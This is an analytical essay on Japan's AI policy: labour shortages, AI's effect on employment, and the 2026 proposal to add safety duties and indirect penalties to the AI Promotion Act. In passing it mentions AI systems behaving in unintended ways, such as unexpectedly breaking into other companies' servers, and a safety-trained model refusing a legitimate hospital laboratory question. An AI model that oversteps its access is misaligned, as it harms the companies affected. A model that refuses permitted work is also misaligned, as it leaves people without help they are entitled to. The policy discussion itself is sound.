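The government's answer to the problem of manual work is physical AI, which perceives its surroundings and controls robots, vehicles or other machines. In the second plan, the government expects "vertical AI", software built for one industry, to come first. This software will turn its users' experience, including unwritten know-how, into data that physical AI can then use to act in the real world. The plan mentions care, construction and logistics among the fields for both kinds of AI. Asao and colleagues based their ratings on what AI could do at the time, and they also expected that progress in AI could open more occupations to it.

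Self-driving vehicles are the most convincing example, because they could fill jobs for which transport companies cannot find workers. Robots for care homes and building sites are further from being able to replace workers. News On Japan's *Hitachi Turns to AI to Ease Labor Shortages* described the company's exhibition in September 2026, including arms that grip screws and robots that carry goods. Hitachi's chief executive cited a projected shortage of 11 million workers by 2040, but these machines work in factories, where Japan already has many robots. Asao and colleagues note that Japan had one of the world's highest densities of factory robots in 2022 but few robots outside factories, and that labour shortages reached a record in 2024. Those robots were mostly older machines, so they only partly show what newer ones can do.

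The Cabinet Office's slides compare nine humanoid robots, of which five are American, three Chinese and one Norwegian. Most are meant for factories, warehouses or homes, and none is listed for care or construction. Their batteries last two to five hours. But production is growing quickly. Unitree, a Chinese company, made 5,500 in 2025 and aimed for 10,000 to 20,000 in 2026. If such robots become able to do care work, Japan may have to import them.

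The government's spending assumptions do not give physical AI priority either. In the Japanese draft of the second plan, the Cabinet Office expected public and private investment up to fiscal 2040 to total 10.5 trillion yen in physical AI, 23.1 trillion in vertical AI and 68 trillion in semiconductors. Some of the chips will go into robots, but the relative sizes of these figures suggest that industrial strategy matters at least as much as the labour shortage. One expert who advised on the plan said that physical AI had lagged behind language models because it was harder, and warned against relying on it alone. Another thought Japan's best chances were in fields such as manufacturing, medicines and disaster response.

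### Concern about job losses

The government wanted AI to make up for the shortage of workers, but it also worried that people would lose their jobs to AI. In its first plan, it promised to analyse the effects on employment and support retraining. In the second, it expressed concern that AI agents could affect jobs and widen inequality. It plans to survey companies and workers by March 2027 and estimate the effects on employment and wages in each occupation.

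Labour shortages and job losses can occur at the same time because current AI is best at clerical work, where applicants already outnumber openings. Women are more at risk than men, according to Asao and colleagues, because more of them work in occupations with high exposure to AI and low complementarity with it.

The government wants to retrain people as "advanced essential workers", who would use digital technology to earn more than essential jobs pay today. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and the labour market in Japan* recommends vocational training for people who lose their jobs to AI and more help from public job centres. But it expects that some will find it hard to move to more skilled work or to another region, and suggests creating jobs that use the skills they already have. If few office workers make either move, AI could raise unemployment among office workers in Tokyo while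 care homes in Akita still cannot find staff.

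## The case for binding duties and the proposed amendment of 2026

Some critics of the AI Promotion Act believe that its lack of firm rules could slow the spread of AI. Keita Nakayama (2025), in *AI技術をめぐる日本の科学技術法政策の動向と本質的課題*, a conference paper from Waseda University, accepted that leaving out penalties helps to protect Japan's competitiveness. But under the Act, companies are asked only to make an effort and to cooperate. The Act does not specify where lawful use ends or which precautions to take, and Nakayama thought this uncertainty could discourage innovation. The interim report had treated the exact definitions that penalties require as a burden, but if Nakayama is right, companies would benefit from them.

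The government's guidelines under the Act do not remove the uncertainty. According to *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, they neither define "appropriateness" nor set mandatory standards. They encourage each organisation to take voluntary measures that suit its circumstances. A small clinic, unlike a large company, probably can't afford lawyers to work out what that means.

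Nakayama also objected that the Act does not settle whether the developer, the supplier or the owner is responsible when an AI product injures someone. Specialists are discussing this for self-driving cars and medical AI, but the Act provides no general framework. The gap matters for the uses of AI that the government hopes will ease the labour shortage. Fines would not resolve it, because they go to the state and do not determine who compensates an injured patient.

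In a review for the journal *Risk Sciences*, Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo warned that voluntary compliance gives weak protection against rare events with severe consequences, according to KeAi Publishing's *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it* (2026). Concern for its reputation gives a company more reason to prevent frequent, visible harm than to spend money preventing a disaster that may never happen. Wang and Yokoyama also feared that a law built around promoting AI would make it harder to regulate later.

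Members of parliament had left room for regulation from the beginning. In a passage that Nakayama quotes, the upper house committee asked the government to consider regulatory measures, scaled to the risk, if new dangers appeared that existing laws and guidelines could not handle. In April 2026 a panel of the governing Liberal Democratic Party went further, urging the government to consider adding penalties to the Act because of deepfakes and copyright infringement, according to Asia Today's *Japan ruling party seeks AI penalties over deepfakes, piracy*. Newspaper publishers, the recording industry, an anime and film association and a national association of consumer advisers had already commented on the draft interim report, according to the secretariat's summary of the consultation.

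### The defenders' replies

Hiroki Habuka, a professor who analyses Japanese AI policy for the Washington think tank CSIS, has presented the government's approach more favourably. In CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* (February 2025), he wrote that Japan had seemed in early 2024 to be heading for comprehensive regulation, like the European Union and the United States. In CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action* (October 2025), he wrote that the government designed the Act to support AI, "not to restrict it", and was quickly reforming existing rules in many fields so that they would not burden AI.

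So Japan does regulate AI, since a government has no need to relax rules that have no effect. This is a good answer to the claim that companies can do as they like because the Act contains no penalties, but a weaker one to Wang and Yokoyama. Japan's industry laws mostly apply close to the point of use, so they do little about the development and testing of a model that could help someone attack a power grid.

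Wang and Yokoyama themselves explained why voluntary rules might work better in Japan than elsewhere. Japanese ministries have long steered companies through non-binding recommendations, and companies care about compliance and reputation. The government also revises the AI Basic Plan every year, so it can adjust policy without amending the Act.

The government's own experience counts against this defence. Some companies refused to cooperate with its inquiries under Article 16, according to a November 2026 document by Cabinet Office experts, reported by the news site 日本時事新聞 in *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026). The document does not name the companies. If they were foreign, the claim about Japanese corporate culture could still be true, but it would offer little reassurance because Japan gets much of its generative AI from abroad.

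### Why the government reconsidered

In June 2026 the government published a draft of its second AI Basic Plan, which emphasised the growing risk of cyberattacks using AI, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks*. By October the government was also concerned about terrorism using chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and about AI systems behaving in unintended ways. It set up a working group to review the Act under its review clause. On 9 November Prime Minister Takaichi told an international conference on AI security that Japan would revise the Act and related rules.

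The group has seven members and is chaired by Joji Shishido, a professor at the University of Tokyo. Three other members, the lawyers Keiji Tonomura and Atsushi Okada and the Hitotsubashi University professor Naoto Ikegai, were among the five people who wrote a draft on legal governance of AI for a Liberal Democratic Party project team in February 2024. The draft compared how Europe, the United States and China were regulating the most advanced models, and discussed whether Japan needed to do the same. The government chose a law without penalties instead, and less than three years after the draft it asked these three members to help revise that law.

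At the first meeting, on 28 October 2026, members said that voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 worked only in some cases. Article 16 assumes that someone's rights have already been infringed, so one member asked whether the state could demand a report when there was only a danger of harm. Other members did not want an AI law to deal with every problem involving AI, and warned that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether the rules applied to them. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) reports these discussions, drawing on the Cabinet Office's minutes and papers.

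### The drafts of 11 and 18 November

On 11 November, officials showed the group a first draft in which they divided AI systems into those above and below a certain level of performance, and risks into specific ones and all others. They saw a strong need for binding law only where a high-performance system posed one of the specific risks. All other cases would stay under existing laws and guidelines.

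The draft had four parts: a duty to take safety measures, reports to the government, a power to recommend improvements, and a power to issue orders backed by penalties. The officials wanted to start with companies that provide AI as a service because few existing laws apply to them, while criminal law and industry rules already cover much of what users do.

Six companies gave evidence that day. Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary told the group that voluntary efforts by developers were not enough, and supported clear rules and government oversight for developers of the most advanced models. It proposed compulsory reports on serious incidents and a risk report every six months. Google warned against a rigid approach and opposed any duty that companies must meet before releasing a model. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, worried that the burden would fall on domestic companies if foreign ones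 escaped the rules. Anthropic's support is some evidence that such duties need not drive developers away, although a large developer may benefit from rules that smaller rivals find harder to meet.

The group's more detailed draft outline of 18 November split reporting into two duties, one to report serious harm and the other to answer the government's requests for information. It also gave a larger role to the AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluates models. The law would cover foreign services that people in Japan used to a certain extent.

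The group presented all this as a limited exception. It wrote that regulating AI development or use as such was "not appropriate" and that Japan did not need to change its basic policy of promoting AI. It wanted only "indirect" penalties, which would punish a company for ignoring the government rather than for neglecting safety. Wang and Yokoyama had feared that the Act's emphasis on promotion would make later regulation difficult. The government was drafting penalties within 15 months of the Act taking full effect, but the emphasis on promotion still limited what the group was willing to propose.

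### The outline of 27 November

The outline of the bill, presented on 27 November, would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks and report serious AI incidents. The government could recommend improvements, issue orders and punish businesses that disobey them. Jiji thought the drafters had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind (*Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties*, Tuoi Tre News, 2026).

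*日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), published on the Chinese site IT之家, summarises a more detailed report from Kyodo, another Japanese news agency. The duties would apply to services that have a certain number of users in Japan and are powerful enough to cause a serious incident, though the government has yet to set the exact thresholds. Providers would have to make their AI refuse questions about how to carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and stop it from unexpectedly breaking into other companies' servers.

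Suppose a chatbot gives someone working instructions for an attack on a water company. The provider would have to report the incident if it caused serious harm. If the government found the provider's safeguards inadequate, it would first recommend better ones. If the provider ignored the recommendation, the government could order it to act, and only a provider that disobeyed the order would face a penalty for its poor safeguards. A company that had neglected safety for years could therefore avoid punishment by obeying the order.

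Japan's data protection law has had the same weakness, because companies could avoid punishment by stopping a violation when the regulator told them to. In April 2026 the government proposed fines for businesses that repeatedly commit serious violations, as Jiji Press' *Japan to Fine Repeat Personal Info Rule Violators* (2026) reported. The outline of the AI amendment relies on much the same sequence of warnings that the government had just found too lenient for personal data.

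Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reported maximum penalties of 100 million yen (about $628,000) and a year in prison, as well as on-site inspections and the public naming of companies that fail to comply. Jiji's report mentions no amounts, so these figures are less certain than the rest. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and California can fine up to $1 million. A fine of 100 million yen would be trivial for a leading AI company, and the threat of prison would mean little to managers who never go to Japan. Public naming might worry these companies more, especially if they sell to Japanese banks or ministries.

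The government had not yet submitted a bill to parliament. Faisal expected it to do so in the 2027 ordinary session, which usually opens in January.

Most of Japan's AI policy would remain voluntary under the amendment, which addresses the warning about rare disasters much better than the complaints about everyday harm. The new duties would not apply to less capable systems or to people and companies that merely use AI. They also would not cover deepfakes and copyright infringement, the problems that had led the governing party's panel to ask for penalties. An applicant rejected by biased hiring software would have no more protection than under the present Act.

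### From a labour shortage to a law without penalties

A shortage of workers supports a law without penalties only if penalties would slow the adoption of AI and the delay would do Japan more harm than the penalties would prevent. Population decline affects how much harm a delay would do, but it has no direct bearing on whether penalties would cause one.

In surveys, people who do not use AI mainly cite other obstacles. The two most common reasons in the communications ministry's 2025 white paper were having no need for generative AI and not knowing how to use it, each given by about four in ten non-users. Companies were most often unsure how to use it effectively, and they also worried about leaks of internal information and about cost. Shoji Watanabe listed similar obstacles in a September 2025 talk on AI: unclear benefits, fear of malfunctions, and too few IT specialists inside organisations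 that usually pay outsiders to write their software.

Distrust also matters. In surveys by Wang and Yokoyama's team, Japanese respondents scored among the highest of any country on tests of knowledge about AI but had the least confidence in their own understanding. The team concluded that Japanese reluctance has more to do with trust than with acceptance. If so, teaching people more facts about AI may achieve little, but a credible promise that someone is checking the most powerful systems might help.

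Wang and Yokoyama found that personal use rose sharply after the Act was passed and that companies' trial use came close to international levels. But small and medium-sized companies did not catch up with large ones in deploying AI. They lack the money, technical staff and managerial authority to replace old systems and reorganise work around AI, and a law without penalties does not provide these.

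The surveys cannot settle the question because people answered them while Japan had no penalties specific to AI, so they had little reason to mention fines as an obstacle. Penalties might also affect suppliers, who could delay a product or keep it out of Japan before any customer could refuse it. Japanese companies clearly dislike fines. In 2025 the government held back its data protection bill because of resistance from business, The Japan Times reported. It later combined the fines with easier use of personal data, and parliament passed both in July 2026, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026). The government evidently thought it could promote AI and punish misuse in the same law.

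South Korea's workforce is also shrinking, yet its AI law combines support for the industry with fines. A shrinking workforce therefore does not force a country to leave out penalties. It is too early to tell whether the fines slow AI adoption, because the law took effect only in January 2026 and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. The fines are also so small that, even if adoption does not slow, the result would reveal little about the effect of heavier ones.

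### The cost of delay

The government forecasts that faster adoption of AI will add 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth. If penalties delayed that entire gain by a year, output would be roughly 0.2% lower than otherwise for as long as the lag lasted, a loss of about 1.2 trillion yen a year in an economy of about 600 trillion yen. A one-month delay would cost about 100 billion yen a year.

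Penalties that caused a one-month delay would therefore be worth having if they prevented an average of at least 100 billion yen of harm a year, the equivalent of one 2-trillion-yen disaster every 20 years. Nobody knows whether the proposed duties would achieve this, but the threshold is low enough that the government cannot assume the delay would cost more than the harm prevented. The threshold would be more than six times higher if the Cabinet Office's more optimistic productivity estimate of 1.3% a year were right and AI accounted for all of it.

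A labour shortage makes each hour saved by AI more valuable, but it also makes an AI failure more harmful. Japan's need for safe AI therefore grows as it relies more on AI to replace missing workers. For example, a hospital that has used AI to manage with fewer clerks cannot easily go back to paper when a cyberattack shuts its systems down.

### Hospitals and builders

The proposed duties would barely affect the industries with the worst labour shortages. The table shows how the drafts of 18 and 27 November would apply to the companies that might be involved when a hospital uses AI to write up nurses' notes or a builder uses it for safety paperwork.

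| Company | Likely position under the amendment |
|---|---|
| Japanese or foreign provider of a powerful general-purpose model widely used in Japan | Safety duties, incident reports, orders and penalties |
| Software company that builds the model into a product for hospitals or builders | Probably lighter duties or none |
| Provider of a specialised system with little potential for serious harm | Possibly exempt |
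| Hospital or building company that uses the product | No new duties |

The working group thought that the provider of the underlying model should be responsible for safety, and was wary of placing the same duties on every company that builds on it. Duties on the provider could still affect those companies and the hospitals that use their products. A provider might pass on its costs, although a leading developer could spread them over a great many customers. A model trained to refuse questions about biological weapons might also refuse a legitimate question from a hospital laboratory. If the government ordered a provider to suspend a model, every product built on it could stop working at once, and a short-staffed hospital would have nobody to take over the work.
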